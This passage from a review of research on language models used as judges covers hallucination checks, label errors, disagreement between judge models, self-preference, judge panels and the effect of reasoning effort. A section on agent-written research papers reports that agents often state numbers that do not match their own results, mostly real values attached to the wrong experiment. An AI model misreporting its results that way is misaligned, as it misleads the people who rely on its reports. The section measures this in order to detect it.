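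It isn't clear that GPT-6-Sol is better than older models at checking claims against a source. GPT-4o reached 85.1% on RAGTruth's summaries in the Vectara study, though with a different prompt and on only one of the dataset's three tasks. GPT-6-Sol also had to answer without explaining its answer. The prompt can matter more than the model. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.24 with one prompt and 0.77 with another on the same responses. With the worse prompt, 127 of its 130 errors were in the same direction.

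Agreement can be much higher when the claims are precise. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), which tests agents that analyze data over time, the open-weight judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked claims one at a time and agreed with a human annotator on 98.4% of them (kappa 0.92). Both the judge and the annotator had a reference answer. *EVIDENT* (2026) reports kappas of 0.82 to 0.87 for three judges that checked whether agents' claims matched what had appeared on screen. Agreement was lowest when the evidence was visual, such as an icon or a layout.

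A judge may also have to find the source before it can check a claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested agents that look up the court opinions cited in legal texts. GPT-5 found more than 80% of false quotations and misrepresented opinions, while weaker models found about half. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so no judge could have fully checked the citations to them.

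### Are the human labels wrong?

Some of a judge's apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries from two older datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model gave a reason and quoted any unsupported words it found. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the models and the original label didn't all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

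When both models gave a different answer from the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. Atasoy and colleagues conclude that the models detected subtle errors that the original annotators had missed.

But the reviewers saw the models' reasons and quotations before deciding, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced them. The published percentages make it possible to count how often they decided that a summary contained an error:

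| What the models had marked | Reviewers found an error |
|---|---|
| At least one model quoted unsupported words | 94 of 101 cases |
| Neither model did | 13 of 40 cases |

The reviewers almost always found an error when a model had pointed to one. Either the models' quotations were nearly always right, or seeing a quotation made the reviewers more likely to agree. The study can't show which, because nobody reviewed the same cases without the models' output. A future study could add such a review, or include some quotations known to be wrong.

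The procedure favored the models in other ways too. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided, and the models' verdicts counted as two of the five votes. So when both models disagreed with the original label, one reviewer's agreement with them was enough to overturn it. The researchers also didn't recheck cases where the models and the label agreed, so any mistake all three shared counts as a correct verdict.

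Other evidence suggests that these datasets contain many wrong labels. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found unsupported claims in 128 of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labeled consistent. They also used a model to suggest errors, but they told it to err towards suggesting too many, and people rejected the wrong suggestions. Two people checked a sample of 150 summaries and agreed with a kappa of 0.73. *FaithLens* cites an audit of two other benchmarks that found 6.6% of labels wrong and another 9.1% of examples ambiguous.

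Label errors are therefore probably common enough to lower the measured accuracy of good judges. The gains that Atasoy and colleagues report are less reliable, because their method can't separate the effect of correcting labels from the effect of persuading the reviewers.

### Finding the unsupported words

To correct a response, a developer needs to know which part is unsupported, but the boundaries of an error are often unclear. One example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues is a summary that mentions "a record number of sales" when the source doesn't show that the sales were a record. An annotator could mark the whole phrase, "record number" or only "record". The researchers therefore wrote a sentence describing each error and used GPT-4o to match the descriptions that models wrote with those that people had approved. In a sample that people checked, the matching had a precision of 0.95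 and a recall of 0.92.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.67 and missed a third of the errors. GPT-4o's best F1 was 0.59. The errors models missed most often were true details that the source didn't contain, like the name Ryugu in the asteroid example. To find out why, the researchers replaced such details with similar but false ones, for example a different British city. GPT-4o then caught 88.1% of the errors it had previously missed. It had evidently been checking these details partly against its own knowledge instead of the source. A judge that does this is likely to be least reliable on well-known topics, where the model writing the response can also add true facts from memory.

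Models also wrongly flagged summaries for leaving something out, although they were told to check only what the summary contained, and wrongly flagged claims that followed from the source but weren't stated in it. Even when the developer needed only a pass or fail, asking models to list errors and failing any summary with at least one gave a higher F1 than asking directly whether the summary was consistent, because models that gave only a verdict missed more errors.

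Newer models vary widely at this task. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) measures how well models mark the hallucinated words in a text. On English text, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 73.0 and GPT-5.4 had 42.9. This F1 depends on the exact words marked, so it isn't comparable with the F1 of 0.67 for described errors.

### Numbers in papers written by agents

When an AI agent runs experiments and writes a paper about them, the source for its claims is its own result files. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6-Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Commentators have tended to describe such failures as invented results.

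The researchers labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 211 were results rather than settings or other values, and 158 of those matched the right result in the agent's files. The other 53 were unsupported, but 47 of them appeared in the files as results for a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. The remaining 6 had no source in the files, though the agent may have calculated them without saving them. After weighting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values attributed to the wrong experiment, measure or run.

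Searching the files for a number therefore isn't an adequate check. Such a search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the context. Let $C$ be the set of words around the number in the paper and $E$ the set of words that label a matching value in the files. The match scores

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

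which is higher when the two sets share more words. The program then changes the last digits of the number to create up to ten decoys and scores those as well. It certifies the number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the program certified it because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program didn't certify it.

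The researchers compared the program with Claude Opus 5.5, which received the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files:

| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

All 19 of the unsupported numbers that Claude accepted were real values attached to the wrong result. The program made fewer such mistakes but left 80 supported numbers uncertified, so a missing certificate is not evidence of misconduct. The two work best together. Among the 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used to tune any method, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were supported. One person labeled most of the numbers, but a second person who independently labeled 48 of them mostly agreed.

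A number that matches its source can still come from a badly designed experiment, so a judge of research integrity has to consider more than numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the benchmark's instructions and rubric but different software around the model. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6.

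## How verdicts depend on which model is the judge

Replacing the judge model can raise or lower every score, change how the graded systems rank, or move the verdicts closer to or further from human labels. Scores often shift by a lot. Rankings change less often, and mostly between systems with similar scores. Human labels are needed to tell which judge is right, since score and ranking changes only show that the judges differ.

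### Scores shift more than rankings

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MiroEval*, test deep research systems, which search the web over many steps and write long reports. GPT models judged the quality of each report, the accuracy of its claims and the research process behind it. The researchers then had Gemini models regrade six of the systems on the same 70 tasks:

| System | Overall score, GPT judges | Overall score, Gemini judges | Difference |
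|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 77.5 | 90.7 | +13.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 76.7 | 89.9 | +13.2 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 75.5 | 89.8 | +14.3 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 72.9 | 88.8 | +15.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro Deep Research | 69.9 | 86.4 | +16.5 |
| ChatGLM Agent | 65.8 | 82.7 | +16.9 |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, but scores from different judges can't be compared directly. A system that scored 85 with the Gemini judges would seem to beat every system in the GPT column, but five of the six systems scored higher with the Gemini judges than with the GPT judges. This shift in scores is far too large to be noise. On a separate set of 30 tasks, rewording the GPT judges' prompt moved overall scores by at most 1.6 points.

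The Gemini judges also narrowed the gaps between systems. OpenAI's lead over MiroThinker-1.7 fell from 1.2 points to 0.1, and the two swapped places on the process score alone. The overall ranking might have changed if more of the systems had been that close.

For pass-or-fail grading, a simple formula explains why scores move more easily than rankings. Suppose people would pass a share $s$ of a system's answers, and the judge passes a share $r$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The judge then reports a score of

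$$rs + f(1-s) = f + (r-f)s$$

A more lenient judge passes a larger share of wrong answers, $f$. This raises every score, and it raises weak systems' scores most because they have more wrong answers. But the better system still scores higher if $r$, the share of correct answers the judge passes, is larger than $f$ and both rates are the same for every system. Apart from chance, the ranking changes only if the judge's error rates differ between systems by enough to outweigh the real gap between them.

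In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) give agents requests from real research projects and grade the results against checklists. A DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge graded the same 9,874 checklist items and disagreed on 715 (kappa 0.72). In 648 of these cases, DeepSeek failed the item and Qwen passed it, so DeepSeek passed 82.1% of all items and Qwen 88.0%. On 20 tasks that both judges had graded for all seven agents, their rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.96, and most of the changes were swaps between neighboring agents.

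The benchmark's main score counts a task as complete only if every item passes. The 648 items came from 657 graded runs, about one per run, so the choice of judge could move this score by much more than six points. Lin and colleagues had no human labels for these items, so their comparison can't show whether DeepSeek was too strict or Qwen too lenient.

Judges can differ even more than this. *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark* (Zunic) describes a test that Browser Use, a company that sells a service for running web agents, ran itself. Eleven judges graded the same 104 finished runs by an agent built on GPT-5.5. The most lenient judge passed 83.7% of them and the strictest passed 62.5%. All eleven agreed on 57 runs, passing 48 and failing 9, and split on the other 47.

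One of the disputed tasks asked the agent to open a recommended space on a website and report how many followers one of its top contributors had. The list of recommended spaces required a login, so the agent used a different, public space and reported 227 followers. Five judges passed the run and six failed it. They all had the same evidence, but the task didn't specify whether the agent could substitute another space, so clearer criteria might have helped more here than a stronger judge. Because all the runs came from one agent, the test can't show whether changing the judge would change how agents rank. Zunic also doesn't report which judge came closest to the company's human labels for these runs.

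Larger changes in rankings do occur when a judge's errors fall unevenly, as they did on AgentRewardBench and with the weaker judges on MobileJudgeBench.

### GPT and open-weight judges on the same labels

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges using about 541,000 judgments. Much of this evidence concerns preferences, because the judges always chose between two responses. On MT-Bench, the human labels record which of two chat responses people preferred. JudgeBench is closer to grading answers, since its 350 items have labels for objective correctness. The table shows kappa for some of the judges:

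| Judge | Open-weight | JudgeBench (correctness) | MT-Bench (preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.875 | 0.489 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 0.841 | 0.511 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 0.720 | 0.461 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 0.687 | 0.441 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0.606 | 0.457 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 0.545 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No | 0.372 | 0.376 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.309 | 0.451 |
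| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.289 | 0.406 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.283 | 0.465 |

The best open-weight judges did at least as well as the GPT models on JudgeBench. However, the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 to make the judges comparable. They don't list GPT-OSS-120B among the models they changed, so its lead over GPT-5.4 may come partly from reasoning before giving a verdict. With 350 items, a gap of that size could also be partly due to chance.

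The choice of judge mattered much more when grading correctness than when grading preference. Across all 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench but only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A developer who chose a judge for its agreement with people's preferences could end up with one that often can't tell which answer is right.

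Norman and colleagues emphasize that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Most of this gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain most of it. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, whereas the judges with roughly that agreement had kappas near 0.5.

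The study also shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen3-8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again (a reliability of 0.992), but it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. A judge that grades one answer at a time can't have this position bias, but it can repeat other mistakes just as consistently.

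Judges differ less when they grade single criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on students' chemistry answers that teaching assistants had graded criterion by criterion. Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight decision model, agreed with 80.3% of the human labels, compared with 79.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 76.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B also did well at checking mathematical answers in complicated notation. Whether a model is open-weight is therefore a poor guide to how well it judges, although very small open-weight models are usually weak.

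### Larger and newer judges

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive versions of the MiniMax model on four sets of human labels. They compared each judge with the next larger or newer one. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found only two significant gains, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. The larger gain was on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No new MiniMax version was significantly better than the one before.

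Size may still matter above 4 billion parameters. Accuracy on LLMBar continued to rise, to 67.8% for Qwen3-32B, and testing each increase in size separately can miss a gradual improvement. But on 200 technical answers that people had graded on a three-level scale, Qwen3-32B chose the human label 53.0% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 59.5%. The margins of error overlap, so the larger model may not be worse, but there is no sign that its size helped. No judge was best on all four sets. A developer who upgrades a judge should check the new judge against human labels and use it to regrade old results.

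A larger model from the same family can also be clearly worse. The researchers behind *iOSWorld* had six judges grade 128 phone-agent runs by Claude Opus 4.6 that people had also graded:

| Judge | Kappa with people | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
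| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

GPT-5.4 wrongly passed only one run but wrongly failed 27. These counts imply that people passed 52 of the runs (41%), although the paper gives 35.2% elsewhere. GPT-5.4 therefore recognized only 25 of the 52 successes, while its smaller version recognized 44. With 128 runs, the small differences among the top judges could easily be chance, but GPT-5.4 was too strict for chance to explain.

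GPT-5.4 graded the research reports in RuVerBench more leniently, so a judge's strictness on one task is a poor basis for correcting its scores on another.

### Why the highest kappa need not decide

In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three candidate judges for grading agents' answers to legal questions. The candidates and three attorneys graded 341 rubric criteria from 45 answers, and the attorneys' majority verdict served as the human label. In the table, false passes and false fails are shares of all 341 criteria.

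| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | False passes | False fails | Criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 60.7% |
| Attorney majority | | | | | 67.7% |

All three judges agreed with the majority more often than pairs of attorneys agreed with each other (83.4%, kappa 0.644), though matching a majority is easier than matching one person.

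Gemini had the highest kappa, but the researchers chose GPT-5.4 because its false passes and false fails were more balanced. These errors nearly cancelled out, so GPT-5.4's pass rate was only 1.4 points below the attorneys', while Gemini's was almost 7 points below.

Gemini's slightly higher kappa isn't evidence of better grading either, because the two judges had the same raw agreement. Gemini passed fewer criteria, which lowered the agreement expected by chance from about 56% to 54%, and the same raw agreement produces a higher kappa when chance agreement is lower.

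The benchmark passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, so false fails matter more than false passes. GPT-5.4 may therefore be somewhat stricter on whole answers than its errors on single criteria suggest. It still agreed with the attorneys' majority on 86.7% of the 45 answers, close to the 87.9% agreement between attorneys. Drozdov and colleagues don't report this check for Gemini, so the advantage of balanced errors on whole answers is inferred rather than measured.

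A developer might choose Gemini over GPT-5.4 if a lawyer will rely on any answer the judge passes, because avoiding false passes may then matter more than an accurate average. Gemini wrongly passed about 9% of the criteria that the attorneys considered unmet, while GPT-5.4 wrongly passed about 17%.

### Do judges favor their own family?

A judge that is too generous to models from its own maker can change a ranking even when its overall accuracy is high. Earlier work suggests that judges may favor their own output. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that lists self-enhancement among the biases of model judges, and a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng is titled *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*.

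Drozdov and colleagues report no such leniency in their legal test, because each judge agreed least with the attorneys on answers from its own provider's models. But low agreement doesn't show the direction of the errors, since a judge that passed too many of its own provider's answers would also disagree with the attorneys. Separate counts of false passes and false fails for each provider would be better evidence.

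The check in *iOSWorld* is more informative. The benchmark's usual judge is GPT-5.4 Mini, so the researchers had a Gemini judge regrade runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini's pass rates on these runs were 0.8 to 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 Mini's. On Claude's runs, Gemini passed fewer, 35.2% compared with 39.1%, so general leniency doesn't explain the difference. Relative to Gemini, the GPT judge was harder on GPT agents than on Claude. People also labeled 32 of GPT-5.4 Mini's runs and passed 13, while GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge passed 11. On 32 runs by a Gemini agent, it also passed two fewer than people did.

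The regrading in *MiroEval* shows no clear sign that the Gemini judges favored Google's system either. With those judges, Google's system gained 16.5 points, more than one of the two systems with the nearest scores and less than the other.

These results don't refute the earlier reports. A judge of a phone agent mostly examines taps and screenshots, which may carry less of a model's writing style than a chat response does. A judge given a reference answer or explicit criteria also relies less on its own taste. Some favoritism may remain even then. GPT-5.6-Sol graded its own answers about disputed facts slightly more generously than it graded those of the other three models. Self-preference therefore seems to be a risk to test for in each use rather than a fixed amount to subtract from every judge's scores.

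### When a panel of judges helps

A majority vote among several judges can correct an error only if most of them judge that item correctly. Suppose three judges each misjudge 10 of 100 answers. The majority is right about all 100 if no two judges misjudge the same answer, but wrong about 10 if all three misjudge the same ones.

Yang and colleagues measure the overlap with an error correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 when judges err independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. In their model, some items are harder than others for every member of the panel. For three judges that are each right with probability $p$, the model implies that voting adds

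$$p(1-p)(2p-1)\,\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{1+\rho}$$

to their accuracy. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would gain 9.6 points if their errors were independent. The gain falls to 3.6 points with a correlation of 0.3, to 0.5 points with 0.7, and to practically nothing with 0.95.

Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from each model on LLMBar and found high correlations between them, at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax versions. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent, so using judges from different makers doesn't guarantee independence.

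Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often judges of different designs make the same errors. They took 84 of the most confident errors that Jev, a decision model, made on seven sets of human quality ratings, and had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade the same items. The three judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. They also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9% under independence.

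Some of these shared errors may come from the human labels or the rubrics rather than from the judges. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' rubrics didn't mention. In either case, adding another judge wouldn't bring the verdicts closer to the human labels. In the same study, no panel that took the median verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member.

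A panel of judges can still be useful without being more accurate. If one judge is unusually strict or favors models from its own family, the others dilute the effect on the average score. This is a good reason to use judges from several makers when a benchmark compares those makers' models.

Voting can also discard the one correct verdict. Browser Use runs its judge three times on each trajectory and takes the median score. In a typical case Zunic describes, two runs score the trajectory 96 and 98, while the third finds a buried mistake and scores it 10. The median is 96, so the final score doesn't reflect the mistake. The company tried having a fourth model settle such disagreements, but that model's decisions varied so much that the final scores became less stable. When faults are hard to find, it may be better to have a person review any trajectory that gets one very low score.

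Another way to combine judges is to accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to a more expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with Jev as the first judge and each of the three inexpensive language models as the second. This approach often cut the cost of grading by more than half. But even with the best confidence threshold, it was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, because the second judge was rarely given the first one's confident errors and would have repeated most of them. Before paying for a second judge, a developer can count how many of the first one's errors it gets right.

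## Whether more reasoning makes a better judge

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so a judge that gives its verdict first can't base it on reasoning it writes afterward. A judge that reasons first can redo a calculation or check requirements one by one, then use the results to reach its verdict. A mistake in that reasoning can also lead to the wrong verdict.

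Developers can get any capable judge model to reason before its verdict by asking for an explanation in the prompt. Reasoning models do this without being asked, usually at greater length, and some, including the Qwen3 family, let the developer switch the thinking on or off. Some models also have an effort setting that controls how much they think.

Comparing two different models reveals little about the effect of reasoning. For example, the reasoning model o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on FaithBench, but other differences between the two models could explain its lead. Changing the reasoning setting of a single model gives better evidence. Even with reasoning turned off, though, the model may write a short explanation, because many judge prompts ask for one.

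### Prompted explanations

Explaining first doesn't always help a judge score a response. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) had judges score single responses with and without writing an explanation first. Each score was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a judge that gave a 4 a 60% probability and a 3 a 40% probability would score the response 3.6. Judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 of these single-response settings, although an explanation usually helped them choose between two responses.

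The paper suggests that writing out one line of reasoning commits the judge to one score and discards its uncertainty. Consistent with this, dropping the explanation helped the weighted average more than it helped the single most likely score. Losing that uncertainty should matter less for pass-or-fail verdicts, which discard most of it anyway.

Some developers save money by reading the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token instead of having it write a reply. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three Qwen3 judges would not have started with a verdict on 12 to 49% of pairs. When they forced a verdict on such pairs, swapping the two responses reversed it 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judges wrote out their replies. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so a developer who measured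 only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

### Switching thinking on in Qwen3

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. The models judged labeled pairs of responses from RewardBench, choosing the better response in each pair, and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers also tried to help the non-thinking judges with graded examples, a rubric or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. The average covers four categories, including two chat categories not shown, and "reasoning" means mathematics and code.

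| Version of the judge | Average | Reasoning | Safety | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 79.1% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 1.0 |
| No thinking, seven examples | 83.6% | 79.2% | 91.7% | 8.2 |
| No thinking, rubric | 84.0% | 78.5% | 95.3% | 1.3 |
| No thinking, reference answer | 85.3% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 89.7% | 96.1% | 87.7% | 1.8 |

No addition closed the 10.5-point gap on average. The reference answer came closest, recovering about 6 points with less computation than thinking. Examples used too much computation for what they gained, because the judge had to read all seven each time.

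On safety, judges given a rubric scored almost eight points higher than judges that used thinking. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety grading follows a policy, for example on when a refusal is correct, and the rubric states that policy. They report no results for thinking combined with a rubric or reference answer, so the study doesn't show how much thinking helps a judge that already has one.

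Thinking was also not enough to make a very small model a reliable judge. It raised the 0.6-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 51.5% to 70.3% on reasoning tasks, but accuracy on safety and difficult chat stayed below 50%, the level of guessing.

The researchers then tested whether irrelevant changes altered the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts. Thinking raised its average consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% when they swapped the order of the responses, from 86.6% to 91.8% when they added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when they made the worse response longer. But when the prompt named a supposed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert, thinking made the judge slightly less consistent on both kinds of chat. Some of the overall improvement may come from higher accuracy, since a judge that has found the error in a response has less reason to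 rely on the response's position or length.

### When thinking helps, changes nothing or hurts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison on a wider set of pairs. Thinking raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion version and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion version. The gains were largest in mathematics and coding. They were small on safety and factual knowledge, where thinking sometimes lowered accuracy.

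Thinking used 19 times as many tokens with the smallest model and about 6 times as many with the other two. These ratios are much higher than those of Jayarao and colleagues because Zhang and colleagues count only generated tokens, while the other study evidently also includes processing the prompt. Providers typically charge for both but charge more for generated tokens, so the increase in a developer's bill will usually fall between the two studies' ratios.

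The study gives an example of each outcome:

| Question | Judge without thinking | Judge with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| How many factors of 7 are in 50!, the product of the numbers 1 to 50 | Chose the more detailed response, although it miscounted the factors in 49. Wrong | Calculated 7 + 1 = 8 and found the miscount. Right |
| Why Mars looks red | Chose the response that named iron oxide over one that named copper oxide. Right | Made the same choice for the same reason. Right |
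| Which statements about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork are correct | Chose the more detailed response. Right | Criticized that response for not explaining why 128 Hz is better than 256 Hz, and settled on a different option. Wrong |

Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning brought irrelevant considerations into the last case. But the judge without thinking preferred the more detailed response in both the first and last cases and was right in only one of them, so its correct verdict on the tuning fork may have been luck. The thinking judge also seems to have got the medical question itself wrong, which a reference answer could have prevented.

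Jayarao and colleagues provide a better measure of harm, the share of items that only the non-thinking judge got right. This share was similarly low in mathematics and code (1.7%) and in ordinary chat (1.8%). Thinking corrected far more errors in mathematics and code, where only the thinking judge was right on 16.6% of items, compared with 2.7% in chat. There were few errors to correct on easy items. *Multi-Crit* (2025) found a similar pattern with judges that grade responses about images. Thinking clearly helped 8-billion-parameter models but did little for larger ones, and it helped more with verifiable reasoning than with open-ended responses.

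A developer could save money by having the judge reason only where it helps, but the judge itself is bad at deciding when to reason. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Qwen3 judges whether they needed to reason, they answered yes more than 99% of the time. A small separate network, trained on about 40,000 labeled comparisons, decided better. In a test with Llama-based judges, using this network gave 80.4% accuracy at 2.5 times the cost of never reasoning, while reasoning every time gave 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost.

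### Effort in grading proofs

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested judges on Olympiad solutions that experts had graded from 0 to 7. The judge received the problem, a reference solution and the proof to grade. A score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

On an exploratory sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail decisions 72% of the time at minimal reasoning effort and 84% at the highest. The study's other counts imply that the experts failed 68.5% of these proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B did at minimal effort.

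Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such gain on a second sample of 200 proofs. It agreed with the experts on 84% of them at both its default setting and high effort. High effort raised its thinking from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof and the total cost from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, but the corrections and new errors canceled out.

Grayzel concludes that the value of more reasoning effort depends on the model, but the models' different starting points could also explain the results. GPT-OSS-120B started with minimal thinking, whereas Gemini had 2,400 tokens of it by default. Quadrupling Gemini's already long reasoning didn't help, but this doesn't show that Gemini could grade proofs as well without reasoning.

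Running a judge at high reasoning effort can be cheap if the model is inexpensive. At its highest effort, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% agreement over four runs on the second sample, and one run cost $0.32. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 85.5% in a single run costing $32.45. The sample is too small to rank the two, but the study found no sign that the cheaper judge was substantially worse at pass-or-fail grading.

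*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) found an even larger gain, though from a low starting point. Models checked drafts for errors in words such as "here", whose meaning depends on context. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy was 0.156 without reasoning, when it rejected every correct draft, and 0.942 at its highest reasoning effort. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored lower when their effort was raised from levels that already allowed some reasoning.

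### Effort and repeated scoring of students' answers

Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, studied 900 conversations in which high school students explained their mathematics answers to an AI assistant. Judges decided which of two or three criteria each student had met, and the majority verdict of three trained raters was the human label. The table shows kappa with those labels and, in parentheses, the average number of reasoning tokens.

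| Judge | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 (0) | 0.760 (42) | 0.759 (96) | 0.763 (188) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 (0) | 0.705 (40) | 0.752 (108) | 0.763 (194) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 (0) | 0.700 (70) | 0.743 (119) | 0.742 (181) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.713 (0) | 0.710 (0) | 0.782 (716) | 0.771 (417) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not available | 0.794 (100) | 0.788 (120) | 0.793 (124) |

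Accuracy rose with reasoning effort overall, but no step from one level to the next was statistically significant after correction. GPT-5.4's gain at low effort mostly reflects its weak result without reasoning, when it did worse than its two smaller versions. All the judges also wrote a rationale of up to 25 words at every setting, including the one in the first column.

The Mini and Nano versions did worse at low effort. GPT-5.4 improved, though it used about as many tokens at low effort as Mini did, so the explanation suggested in *OSWorld-Pro*, that a small budget cuts thinking short, can't fully explain the drops. Smaller models may make worse use of brief reasoning. In *OSWorld-Pro* too, only the two smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse at low effort, but neither study tested this explanation directly.

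Frohn also had four of the judges score each criterion up to seven times, with little or no reasoning, and took the majority verdict. Kappa rose by less than 0.02 for every model, and the overall gain in accuracy wasn't significant. The judges had little random error to average out. GPT-5.4's repeated verdicts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.94 but with people at only about 0.70, so most of its mistakes recurred each time it scored the same criterion. A single GPT-5.4 call at low reasoning effort reached a kappa of 0.760 at less than a fifth of the cost of seven calls without reasoning, which reached 0.714.

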